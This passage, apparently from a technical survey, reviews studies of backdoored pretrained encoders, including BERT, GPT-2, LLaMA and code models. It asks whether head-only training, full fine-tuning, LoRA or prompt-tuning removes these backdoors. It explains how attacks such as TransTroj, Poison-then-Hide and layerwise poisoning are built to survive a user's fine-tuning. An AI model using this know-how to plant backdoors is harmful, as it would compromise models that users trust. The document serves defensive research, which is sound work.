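The reported 0% applies to training any layer before the 14th. Training the 14th layer also changes the output that the attacker matched, so the attack may well fail in that case too.

A user who followed the attacker's advice to freeze 14 layers would have kept the backdoor, but unfreezing two more would have removed it. The user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, though. Training all 16 layers would cover every possible choice, but clean accuracy fell as the user trained more layers on the same 6,000 or so photographs. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and note that people who reuse a pretrained model rarely have enough data to train all of it.

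As a compromise, they suggest estimating the earliest layer where an attacker could plant the trigger and training from that layer onwards. A user could find that layer by running the attack on the downloaded model. Their own attack worked poorly at layers before the 14th, but an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed there, and the user would then have to train more of the network.

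An attacker can also leave a safety margin by matching the features one layer earlier than necessary. With 15 layers frozen, matching at layer 14 instead of 15 still gave an ASR of 100% on both faces and irises. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.4% on faces and from 90.8% to 89.1% on irises.

### Why the first trained layer matters

The calculation used earlier for a linear head also helps to explain this result. Suppose the user trains just one fully connected layer inside the encoder, and write a(x) for what the frozen layers below pass to it. Gradient descent changes the layer's weights by a sum of terms, one for each training image x_i. For any input x, the layer's output (before its activation function) therefore shifts by

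Δ(x) = Σ_i g_i (a(x_i) · a(x))

where each g_i is a vector that training has built up. The difference between the shift for a triggered input x′ and the shift for the reference input x_ref is

Δ(x′) − Δ(x_ref) = Σ_i g_i (a(x_i) · (a(x′) − a(x_ref)))

If the layers below already give the two inputs similar outputs, the last bracket is close to zero, so training shifts the features of both inputs by about the same amount. The triggered input's features therefore stay similar to those of the reference input.

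In the face model, this condition holds for layers 15 and 16, which receive the outputs that the attacker matched. It doesn't have to hold for layer 13, because the attacker's loss made triggered faces resemble the target person at layer 14 but not at earlier layers. Training an earlier layer can therefore separate them again.

The user's data doesn't stop training from separating the triggered features from the reference features. It includes clean photographs of the target person, which determine where that person's features should go, but no photographs with the trigger. If the two sets of features start within a distance ε of each other, and training shifts the triggered features by Δ_t and the reference features by Δ_r, the new distance is at most ε + ‖Δ_t − Δ_r‖. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and Δ_r is (3, 0). If Δ_t is (3, 0.1), the features stay within 0.2 of each other. If Δ_t is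 zero, they end up about 3 apart.

The formula for Δ is only approximate when several layers train at once, because a(x) then changes during training. It also doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail, because the triggered features may drift away from the reference features without crossing a decision boundary, especially if the learning rate is low or training is short. But the formula does suggest that full fine-tuning should be least effective against triggers that the early layers already represent much like the target class.

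### Backdoors tied to a single recording or photograph

Full fine-tuning did little to stop the attacks that Ji and colleagues tested in 2018 on speech, skin lesions, faces and a driving system. Their trigger is one particular input, such as a single recording of a spoken digit, together with slightly noisy copies of it, rather than a pattern that works on any input. The attacker changes a small share of the encoder's weights so that the encoder gives this input features like those of a reference input from another class.

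For speech, they took an encoder pretrained on spoken digits and adapted it to a second collection of 4,684 digit recordings. A classifier built on the clean encoder was 82.2% accurate. They ran 100 attacks per experiment, each with its own trigger recording and target digit, and chose only recordings that the clean system classified correctly. Their success rate is therefore the share of attacks that worked, not the share of triggered inputs that one backdoored model misclassified.

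| System | What the user trained | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Head only | 100% |
| Spoken digits | Head and encoder | 96% |
| Skin lesions | Head and encoder | 98% |
| Faces | Head and encoder | 97% |

Training only the head made the speech classifier about 12 percentage points less accurate than training the encoder too. Ji and colleagues concluded that head-only training might not be practical, and used full fine-tuning in all their other tests. The accuracy gain alone justified training the speech encoder, but doing so stopped only about 4 in 100 attacks.

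Longer training didn't remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate on skin lesions settled at about 96% after 400 passes through the data, and its success rate on speech barely changed after 125. Using a larger head lowered the success rate on speech to between 91% and 94%, and one design lowered the rate on skin lesions to 80%.

They also attacked a system that predicts steering angles from three cameras, each with its own encoder. The user again trained the whole system. With one malicious encoder out of three, the squared error on the trigger scenes was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the clean system.

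These results look quite different from the 0% in the face test. A low learning rate doesn't explain them, because Ji and colleagues used 0.001 with the Adam optimiser, which is fairly high for fine-tuning. They argue that large networks have enough capacity to memorise one input without disturbing the rest. Training on other inputs might then leave that memory intact. To support their argument, they removed half the filters from the face encoder. The attack then succeeded less often, but the classifier also became much less accurate.

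The depth of the altered weights mattered here too, and the attack worked best at a layer between the speech encoder's input and output. Small changes were enough close to the output, but full fine-tuning tended to undo them. Close to the input, the attacker had to make large changes that harmed accuracy.

An attack that targets a single input is less flexible than a sticker that works on any road sign, because the attacker has to know the input in advance and get it, or something very close to it, into the system. That might be realistic for a face photograph the attacker plans to submit, but it would be of little use against a camera on a moving car, where no two frames are quite the same.

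### BadEncoder after full fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues compared head-only training with full fine-tuning on encoders carrying the *BadEncoder* backdoor, which makes them represent any image containing the trigger much like a reference input. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL10 and used the original attack code. In both regimes, they trained each classifier for up to 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0003.

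With the CIFAR-10 encoder and STL10 as the user's task, the ASR was 99.8% after head-only training. One pass of full fine-tuning, which took 0.004 GPU-hours (about 14 seconds), reduced it to 12.7%. Jia and colleagues had measured a baseline of 10.38% for a clean encoder on this task, so the attacker retained almost no control over the label.

This fits the calculation above. *BadEncoder*'s white square looks nothing like a truck, so the early layers presumably respond to the two quite differently, and their features become similar only in later layers. Sha and colleagues report that full fine-tuning removed the backdoor immediately in all their tests with *BadEncoder*. They say this defence requires no extra work, since many users fine-tune the encoder anyway.

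They measured an attack success rate of 0.2% with a frozen STL10 encoder on CIFAR-10. Because the attack failed even when only the head was trained, this result doesn't help show what changes when encoder layers are trained too. Jia and colleagues had reported a success rate of 98.51% for an STL10 encoder with a classifier head for everyday objects.

The head's settings probably didn't cause this discrepancy, since the attack worked with every variation that Jia and colleagues tried. A more plausible cause is a misclassified reference input, like the third truck in the original tests. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their own attack on CIFAR-10, where one photograph of a dog, used as the only reference input, gave an ASR of 6.43% because the classifier didn't recognise it as a dog.

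An error in the evaluation could also produce a figure near zero. If the reference input belonged to one class and the test counted images assigned to another, a successful attack would score close to 0%. Counting the labels given to triggered images would show whether they all went to one class, but telling the two explanations apart would also require checking which label the head gives the reference input.

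### Learning rate and conventional backdoors

Sha and colleagues also planted five kinds of backdoor in ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, replaced the output layer, and fine-tuned all layers on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. For the *BadNets* attack with CIFAR-10 as the new task, the ASR was 37.8% after one pass through the training data and still around 20% after 20 passes. About 10% would be expected by chance, so a weak effect apparently remained after fine-tuning.

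Super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, worked better. The rate varies between 0.0003 and 0.1 at first, then has a lower maximum later. Within three passes, this method reduced the ASR of the same attack to 9.6%.

The learning rate mattered even more when the user kept the original task. At 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 passes. At 0.001, it fell gradually over 100 passes, and at 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one pass. The highest rate also reduced clean accuracy, which is why Sha and colleagues alternate between high and low rates. Fine-tuning the whole network can therefore remove a backdoor in minutes or barely weaken it, depending on the learning rate.

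### Cases where BadEncoder survives

Wang and colleagues (2025) found that *BadEncoder* can survive full fine-tuning. They attacked three encoders pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on six tasks for 20 passes. The table gives BadEncoder's ASR after this training and the lowest of the three ASRs for their own attack, TransTroj.

| Task | Classes | Training images | *BadEncoder*, ResNet-18 | *BadEncoder*, VGG-11 | *BadEncoder*, ViT-B/16 | TransTroj, lowest of three |
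|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 9.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 39,200 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Caltech 101 | 101 | About 6,900 | 1.0% | 59.0% | 0.1% | 94.0% |
| Caltech 256 | 256 | About 23,800 | 26.9% | 33.6% | 0.1% | 91.5% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,680 | 81.3% | 75.1% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

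With ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the figures for CIFAR-10 agree with those of Sha and colleagues. But their claim that full fine-tuning always removes this backdoor clearly doesn't fit the figures for cat and dog breeds or for Caltech 256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object.

The amount of training is probably part of the explanation. Twenty passes over 3,680 pet photographs show the network 73,600 images, compared with a million for CIFAR-10. ImageNet also contains many dog breeds, so the encoder may not have to change much to recognise pets. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0001 for these two networks, a third of the rate Sha and colleagues used. These differences don't explain the Caltech 101 results, where the same attack reached 1.0% with one network and 59.0% with the other.

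Fine-tuning may have failed to remove the backdoor from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, although its results look like the clearest success. On CIFAR-10, the model labelled 97.85% of clean images correctly and had an ASR of only 0.09%. If the test set included the target class, a harmless trigger would have given an ASR of about 10%, so this trigger must have moved nearly all the target-class images to some other label. In that case, the encoder still responded strongly to the trigger after 20 passes of full fine-tuning, and the attacker had only lost control of the label.

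Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on NeuBA, which ties its triggers to fixed vectors. Its ASR was 2.9% to 13.7% on ResNet-18, 48.7% to 63.9% on VGG-11, and 56.3% to 82.0% on the transformer. They fine-tuned the transformer at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other two, so its higher ASR could be due to the lower learning rate, the architecture, or both.

The number of fine-tuning passes also matters. In one run on Caltech 256, NeuBA's ASR fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth. A user who stopped after the second pass because accuracy was already good enough would have left the backdoor almost intact.

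### Triggers that already resemble the target class

TransTroj kept an attack success rate above 90% in all 18 combinations of encoder and task. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The attacker first designs the pattern so that the clean encoder gives triggered images features similar to those of the target class, then trains the encoder to make the features more similar.

Wang and colleagues argue that this first similarity doesn't depend on the backdoor, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. That is too strong, because fine-tuning changes how the encoder responds to images in general. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If a trained layer receives similar inputs from triggered images and from real images of the target class, training will tend to shift its outputs for both in the same direction. The user's own photographs of the target class would then help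 keep the trigger working.

A comparison of triggers by Wang and colleagues supports this. They varied only the trigger, used "sunflower" as the target, and fine-tuned the whole network on three tasks.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Faint stripes | 1.4% | 90.6% | 74.7% |
| Faint random noise | 1.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Designed to resemble the target | 100% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

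Only the designed trigger survived fine-tuning on all three tasks. The patch and the stripes each survived well on at least one, so fine-tuning is an unpredictable defence.

Wang and colleagues don't report the same trigger's ASR on a clean encoder after fine-tuning. Because the trigger already resembles the target class in a clean encoder, it might fool some classifiers without any backdoor. The ASRs therefore measure what an attacker can achieve, but not how much of that comes from the altered weights.

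TransTroj also allows a direct comparison of training regimes on one encoder, CLIP. The head had two hidden layers.

| Task | ASR, head only | ASR, full fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, head only | Clean accuracy, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Caltech 101 | 100% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Caltech 256 | 100% | 99.1% | 89.7% | 86.8% |

Full fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate by about one percentage point at most. It improved clean accuracy noticeably on CIFAR-100 but reduced it on Caltech 256.

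A more drastic form of partial retraining replaces the weights in the encoder's last few layers with random ones before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18, which has 17 convolutional layers, on the cat and dog breeds, averaging results over 100 trials. The ASR stayed high until they re-initialised the last four convolutional layers, when it fell from 99.73% to 32.92% and clean accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

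Resetting the last few layers to random weights erases whatever the attacker stored there. Yet a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label, compared with about 3% expected by chance, even after accuracy had dropped by almost nine points. The trigger must therefore have had much of its effect earlier in the network. A user who only fine-tunes the last few layers changes them less than a reset does, and would probably keep the backdoor.

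### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed their attack, Poison-then-Hide, to target users who fine-tune the whole model. They compared it with NeuBA, the Latent Backdoor, the Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB) and the Hibernated Backdoor. The user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, and the target class was "parking lot". All figures are averages over five runs.

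| Attack | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | 0.3% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 2.3% |
| NeuBA | 7.5% | 97.8% | 92.6% | 7.5% |
| FAB | 2.8% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 22.4% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 68.1% | 7.0% | 93.1% | 12.3% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 2.1% | 0.01% | 92.9% | 87.1% |

NeuBA's drop in ASR from 97.8% to 7.5% mostly shows that the classifier learned the task, rather than that fine-tuning erased a backdoor. NeuBA's ASR here is again the share of triggered images that the classifier got wrong. Before fine-tuning, the classifier also got 92.5% of clean images wrong, so the trigger can have added only about 5 percentage points and may not have had much effect. After fine-tuning, the classifier got 7.4% of clean images and 7.5% of triggered ones wrong, so the trigger clearly had no effect by then.

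Before fine-tuning, FAB's classifier had an accuracy of 2.8%. A classifier that called every photograph a parking lot would have about the same accuracy, and its ASR would be near 100% with or without a trigger, so FAB's ASR at that stage may not be due to the trigger. The Latent Backdoor's ASR was only 1.3% before fine-tuning, so the 2.3% afterwards isn't evidence that fine-tuning removed anything.

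The figures after fine-tuning are easier to interpret because all five classifiers were then about 93% accurate. With 45 classes, a trigger with no effect would give an ASR of roughly 2%, so FAB and the Hibernated Backdoor kept some effect, and Poison-then-Hide kept a very strong one. Poison-then-Hide was weaker on CLIP, with an ASR of 60.4% after fine-tuning, but the next highest ASR there for an attack with a target label was 2.1%.

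The attack may have succeeded partly because the attacker's data came from the same collection as the user's, although no image appeared in both. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested fine-tuning by the user on UC Merced, a different set of aerial photographs. The flip rate was 87.5% with ResNet-50, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta.

The attack failed when the user's images looked too different from those the attacker had prepared for. An attack prepared for house-number photographs had a flip rate of 0.04% against a user who fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same. The classifier had still learned its task, with 99.39% accuracy.

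Having more data doesn't necessarily protect the user. In one test on house numbers, the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, and the ASR was still 55.3%. The content of the images mattered more. If the user's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had altered, the ASR fell from 99.65% to zero. With copies of only half of them, the results varied greatly from run to run. A user who happens to train on the same public dataset as the attacker might benefit from this, but can't plan for it.

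Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA in a single run on house numbers. The ASR was 54.98%, about the same as the 54.10% average for full fine-tuning. One run can't establish much about parameter-efficient methods in general, but it shows that they don't always prevent this kind of attack.

Jin and colleagues ran no test in which the user trained only the head. The ASR of 0.01% before fine-tuning doesn't show whether a new head on the frozen encoder would respond to the trigger, because that classifier was right about only 2% of clean photographs. They also say that their theory doesn't explain how fine-tuning activates the backdoor, so it can't predict whether a new head would respond.

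Further fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor that a defence has weakened. Jin and colleagues removed the least active channels from a fine-tuned classifier, which cut its ASR to 20.1% but also its clean accuracy from about 93% to 62%. When they fine-tuned it again on clean images to recover the accuracy, the ASR rose to 47.6%.

### What unfreezing guarantees

With a frozen encoder, the attacker knows that the triggered features will stay the same. If the user trains a layer early enough to affect those features, the attacker can no longer be sure of this, but the user still can't be sure that the backdoor will fail. The 0% for faces and the 12.7% for *BadEncoder* are results for particular triggers, learning rates and datasets. The user can't check whether they carry over to another encoder, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

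Min and colleagues saw backdoors recover quickly after other defences, and the same can happen after fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier until its ASR fell from 95.4% to 7.3%, then let the attacker train it on data in which a tenth of the images carried the trigger. The ASR returned to 93.5% within two passes through the data, whereas a clean network needed seven to reach a similar level. Sha and colleagues kept the original task, so a new head might slow the recovery.

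Replacing every weight, the most a user can do without choosing another network, doesn't remove the backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid in a network's code. In their test on Belgian traffic signs, it outlasted two backdoors stored in the weights. One, which the attacker had written directly into the weights, disappeared after a single training pass, and the other, a *BadNets* backdoor, faded slowly.

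The backdoor in the code connects the raw image to a later layer, where a small checkerboard in the image produces very large activations. It needs no trained weights. When the user discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs of faces, the other two backdoors were gone, but the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to random guessing. To remove this backdoor, the user would have to inspect and change the code that defines the network.

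## Frozen and fine-tuned language models

Researchers have mostly tested backdoors in language models by fine-tuning the whole encoder, as with NeuBA and predefined output representations, or by training small parts added to it. Few studies have trained only a head. Two that did found attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% in most settings, but the rates were sometimes much lower when the attacker knew too little about the user's task.

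### Linear heads on frozen sentence features

In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT as a sentence encoder. Their attacker trains a clean copy of BERT further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar features, and plants a backdoor during that training. The trigger is a rare string such as "cf". The training moves the features of any sentence containing the trigger towards those of a target sentence, which serves as the reference input. The attacker then republishes the model as an improved sentence encoder.

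The user freezes this encoder and trains logistic regression, a linear head, on its features. In the main tests, the target sentence praised a documentary.

| Task | Target label | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | Positive | 98.63% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Positive | 100% |
| Customer reviews | Positive | 91.73% |
| Short expressions of opinion | Positive | 100% |
| Pairs of sentences | Paraphrase | 99.86% |
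| Subjective and objective sentences | Subjective | 57.06% |

All six tasks have two labels, and Chen and colleagues report no baseline attack success rate (ASR). If the test sentences included both labels, a trigger with no effect could still give an ASR of around 50%, so the backdoor may account for only half of an ASR of 100%. The paraphrase result is stronger evidence because each test pair combined the target sentence with some other sentence containing the trigger, and a head trained on a clean encoder should rarely label such a pair as paraphrases.

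The weak result on subjective sentences fits the earlier calculation about margins. The head labelled the target sentence "subjective" with low confidence, so the sentence's features lay near the decision boundary, and a triggered sentence with slightly different features could fall on the other side. Chen and colleagues checked this by changing the target sentence. The ASR was above 95% when the head was more than 90% confident about the target sentence, and the attack often weakened when the head's confidence was below 60%. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose a target sentence that the head will label confidently.

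The attacker's training data also mattered. The results in the table come from an attacker who had labelled pairs of sentences. With unlabelled Wikipedia sentences instead, the ASR was only 35.46% on customer reviews and 40.12% on subjective sentences.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker wants only to cause errors and trains the encoder to give each triggered sentence the negative of its clean features. A linear head with two classes then reverses its answer unless the difference between its offsets is too large, as with the opposite vectors that Shen and colleagues used. The head's error rate on triggered sentences therefore tends to rise with its accuracy on clean ones.

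On customer reviews containing the trigger, a classifier head had 88.87% accuracy with a clean encoder and 19.28% with the backdoored encoder. Reversing every prediction of the clean classifier would have given about 11%. On subjective sentences, where the first version of the attack had worked poorly, the trigger reduced accuracy by 86% relative to its original value. A frozen, backdoored encoder can therefore make a classifier fail on text with the trigger, even in a task where the attacker has little control over the label.

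### Training the head alone or the whole network

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared training with the language model frozen and with it fine-tuned, using the same attack, TrojanLM. The attack's trigger is a natural-sounding sentence containing one or two words the attacker picked, such as "Alice".

To backdoor the encoder, the attacker attaches a temporary one-layer head. The attacker trains both the head and the encoder on clean texts, but updates only the encoder on triggered texts. The temporary head therefore learns only from clean texts, as the user's head will, and the encoder learns to produce features for triggered texts that such a head classifies as the target label. The attacker then discards the temporary head.

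The user in these tests trained a new classifier to find toxic comments on Wikipedia. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger. XLNet is another pretrained text encoder.

| Encoder | What the trigger should do | ASR, head only | ASR, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Make harmless comments "toxic" | 94.5% to 99.3% | 91.8% to 95.5% |
| BERT | Make toxic comments "harmless" | 96.8% to 98.5% | 96.3% to 97.0% |
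| XLNet | Make harmless comments "toxic" | 90.5% to 90.8% | 86.3% to 88.5% |
| XLNet | Make toxic comments "harmless" | 95.8% to 96.8% | 95.8% to 96.3% |

Full fine-tuning never lowered the attack success rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the triggers rarely appear in the user's data, so training does little to change the model's response to them. Fine-tuning also didn't improve the AUC on clean comments, which was about 0.98 in both cases, possibly because the attacker had already trained the encoder on similar comments.

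There is no baseline attack success rate (ASR) here, but Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge comments with and without a trigger sentence. People changed their answer 16% of the time, so a clean classifier might also change some of its answers. That would explain only a small part of these ASRs.

In these tests, the attacker had a sample of the user's own data. When the attacker had only tweets, the attack success rate (ASR) with head-only training was still 89.5% to 97.3%. The attack was less reliable when the attacker prepared one encoder for two possible tasks, toxic comment detection and question answering. It worked at least 92% of the time on question answering, but on toxic comments the ASR was only 43.5% to 53% in four of the six settings. Those four rates are probably well above the baseline, since the tests started from comments of the opposite class, but a spammer or troll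 would still fail about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator, so that the trigger would make it produce abusive text. With most of the network frozen, 94% to 97% of its responses to triggered prompts were toxic, compared with 74% to 80% after full fine-tuning. This gap is much larger than the one for classifiers, but the experiment doesn't test head-only training because the system has no classifier head.

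### Training small parts added to a frozen model

Many users of language models choose parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with four such methods, LoRA and three that learn prompts. Prompt-tuning trains the prompt vectors directly, P-tuning v1 produces them with a small network, and P-tuning v2 adds them at every layer.

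The attacker knew the user would classify film reviews as positive or negative, but did not know which dataset the user would train on. The attacker planted the backdoor with reviews from IMDB, and the user then trained on clean reviews from SST-2. The trigger was the rare word "mn", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, or a particular sentence structure. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT, and LLaMA is a much larger language model from Meta.

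| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
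| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% | Not reported |

Full fine-tuning gave the lowest ASR in every row. Zhao and colleagues give no baselines, but some of these figures are so low that the tests can't have included many texts already in the target class. An ASR of 9.4% from a classifier with 95.6% accuracy on clean text suggests that little of the backdoor was left. The results for sentence structure are harder to interpret, because rewriting a review to fit a template can obscure its meaning and cause even a classifier with no backdoor to mislabel it.

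On RoBERTa, P-tuning v2 averaged 58.8% over the three triggers, compared with 90.4% for v1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to v2's larger number of trainable parameters, which gives training more opportunity to overwrite the backdoor. On BERT, the averages were 91.7% for v2 and 95.5% for v1, so the number of parameters can't be the only factor.

Full fine-tuning also lost much of its advantage in some tests where the attacker had the user's actual dataset. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, the ASR after full fine-tuning rose from 14.2% to 99.7%, but for BERT with the word trigger, it fell from 77.6% to 45.8%.

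Wei and colleagues saw a similar difference when they varied how much data the user had. As the training set grew, the backdoors gradually faded with fine-tuning but persisted with prompt-tuning.

### Whether the user had a new head

LoRA and prompts add parts that can change the encoder's features, which a new head can't do. That should make the attack harder, so the high attack success rates in these experiments suggest that the response to the trigger would also survive in a fully frozen encoder.

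But the user in these experiments may also have kept the attacker's classifier head. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who continues training the poisoned model on the same two labels, and they don't mention replacing its classifier. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) used the same pair of datasets and measured accuracy on SST-2 before the user had trained anything. Accuracy was 75.8% for BERT, 81.3% for RoBERTa and 51.1% for LLaMA. A model with a new, random head would score about 50%, so BERT and RoBERTa in that study must have arrived with a working classifier. LLaMA's score doesn't show whether it did too.

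An old head already links the trigger to the attacker's label, but a new head would have to learn that link from clean data. A 100% attack success rate under LoRA therefore does not guarantee the same rate when only a new head is trained. The tests on frozen BERT features and TrojanLM are better evidence for new heads, and they show that a poorly placed target can make the attack fail.

### Why LoRA can leave a backdoor in place

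LoRA fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Luong and Chen, who treat the model as a linear classifier in their analysis, argue that this depends more on the size and direction of LoRA's changes than on their low rank. A common explanation is that low-rank matrices can't express the changes needed to remove the backdoor.

Suppose that, on a triggered text, the attacker's label leads the correct one by B before tuning. On the clean version of the text, LoRA's update raises the correct label's score relative to the attacker's by at least G. The trigger changes that gain by at most H. If the user multiplies the update by s, the correct label's lead on the triggered text is at least

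−B + s(G − H)

If G is greater than H, the model predicts the correct label once s exceeds B/(G − H). With B = 6, G = 2 and H = 0.5, the update would have to be more than four times as strong as it was. A low-rank update can pass this threshold if it is large enough and mostly points in directions that help with clean text.

Luong and Chen express the threshold through singular values, the largest of which says how much a matrix can stretch an input:

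s* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of LoRA's update. The three ρ terms are the strengths B, G and H with the matrix sizes divided out. The formal statement defines ρ_bd as a minimum strength for the backdoor, but for the argument to work it should be the actual strength or a maximum, since a stronger backdoor takes a larger update to overcome.

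In BERT and RoBERTa, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre across the layers, so ordinary LoRA could not reach the threshold. The researchers think this is partly because the poisoned model already does the user's task fairly well, which leaves little for training to change. To test this explanation, they designed RoRA, a variant that pushes the update towards clean-task directions and enlarges it after training. RoRA substantially lowered the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high.

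If they are right, LoRA should remove more when the user's task is further from the attacker's. Some image results are consistent with this. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in a vision transformer using ImageNet, then tuned it with LoRA on other datasets. The ASR of an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor fell from 91.2% to 4.5% on Caltech 101, but only from 97.9% to 63.6% on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs.

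In their own attack, the attacker simulates a few steps of training on ImageNet and adjusts the weights and the trigger so that the backdoor works after those steps. An additional loss keeps the model's behaviour before tuning close to that of a clean model. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% before LoRA and above 99% afterwards on all five new datasets. A user therefore can't rely on LoRA either to preserve a backdoor or to remove one.

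### Poisoning the early layers

An attacker who expects full fine-tuning can plant the backdoor in the layers that fine-tuning changes least. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning a language model mostly changes the upper layers. An ordinary attack also mostly changes the upper layers, because it computes its loss from the last layer's output, so the user's fine-tuning can undo it.

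Their attacker instead applies a loss at every layer. Let h_i be the vector for BERT's start-of-text marker after layer i, and h′_i the same vector when the text carries the trigger. One linear head F, shared by all layers, classifies both:

L = Σ_i [ ℓ(F(h′_i), target label) + ℓ(F(h_i), correct label) ]

Because of the first term, even the early layers give triggered texts features that F assigns to the target class. The later layers then receive similar inputs for triggered texts and real texts of that class. This should help the backdoor survive training, as in the image experiments on depth.

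Li and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and spam (Lingspam and Enron), in a setting where the user fine-tunes the model. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are calculated only on texts outside the target class.

| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | Ordinary attack | Layerwise attack | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
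| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9% | 14.4% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 17.7% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7% | 44.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 32.2% |

For film reviews, the user's learning rate was five times the attacker's. Fine-tuning at that rate removed nearly all of the ordinary attack's effect, but the layerwise attack still worked on about half of the SST-2 reviews. Li and colleagues suspect that the layerwise attack did worse on IMDB because IMDB reviews average 230 words, compared with 10 for SST-2, so a single trigger has less influence. The layerwise attack also lowered clean accuracy on film reviews by about two to five points, although the ordinary attack lowered it nearly as much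 in most cases.

An attacker doesn't need to target the encoder's early layers when the user trains only a new classifier head, because the whole encoder stays frozen. Poisoning the early layers matters more when the user also unfreezes the last few layers, since the early ones still don't change.

Encoders for program code have the same weakness. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) describes an attack on three pretrained code models, which users then fine-tune on clean data for three software engineering tasks. The average attack success rate reached 91.62%, and performance on the tasks fell by 1.26%. Because the users trained the encoder too, the result mainly shows that fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors from code models either.

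### When fewer trainable parameters protect the user

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that training fewer parameters can keep a backdoor out. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but in Zhu and Qin's experiments the encoder was clean and the attacker had poisoned the user's training data.

In this case, the user starts with a model that has no special response to "mn" or "cf" but might acquire one during training. Zhu and colleagues observed that RoBERTa first learned what most examples had in common, such as which words make a review positive, and only later learned the link between the trigger and its label. If training can't reach the second stage, the classifier still works but the backdoor never forms.

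One way to limit training is to generate all the trainable parameters from a small network with a narrow middle layer. On SST-2, narrowing that layer from 32 dimensions to 4 reduced the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%. Fewer passes through the data or a lower learning rate usually had a similar effect. But ordinary LoRA and adapters didn't protect the user well, so a parameter-efficient method isn't enough by itself.

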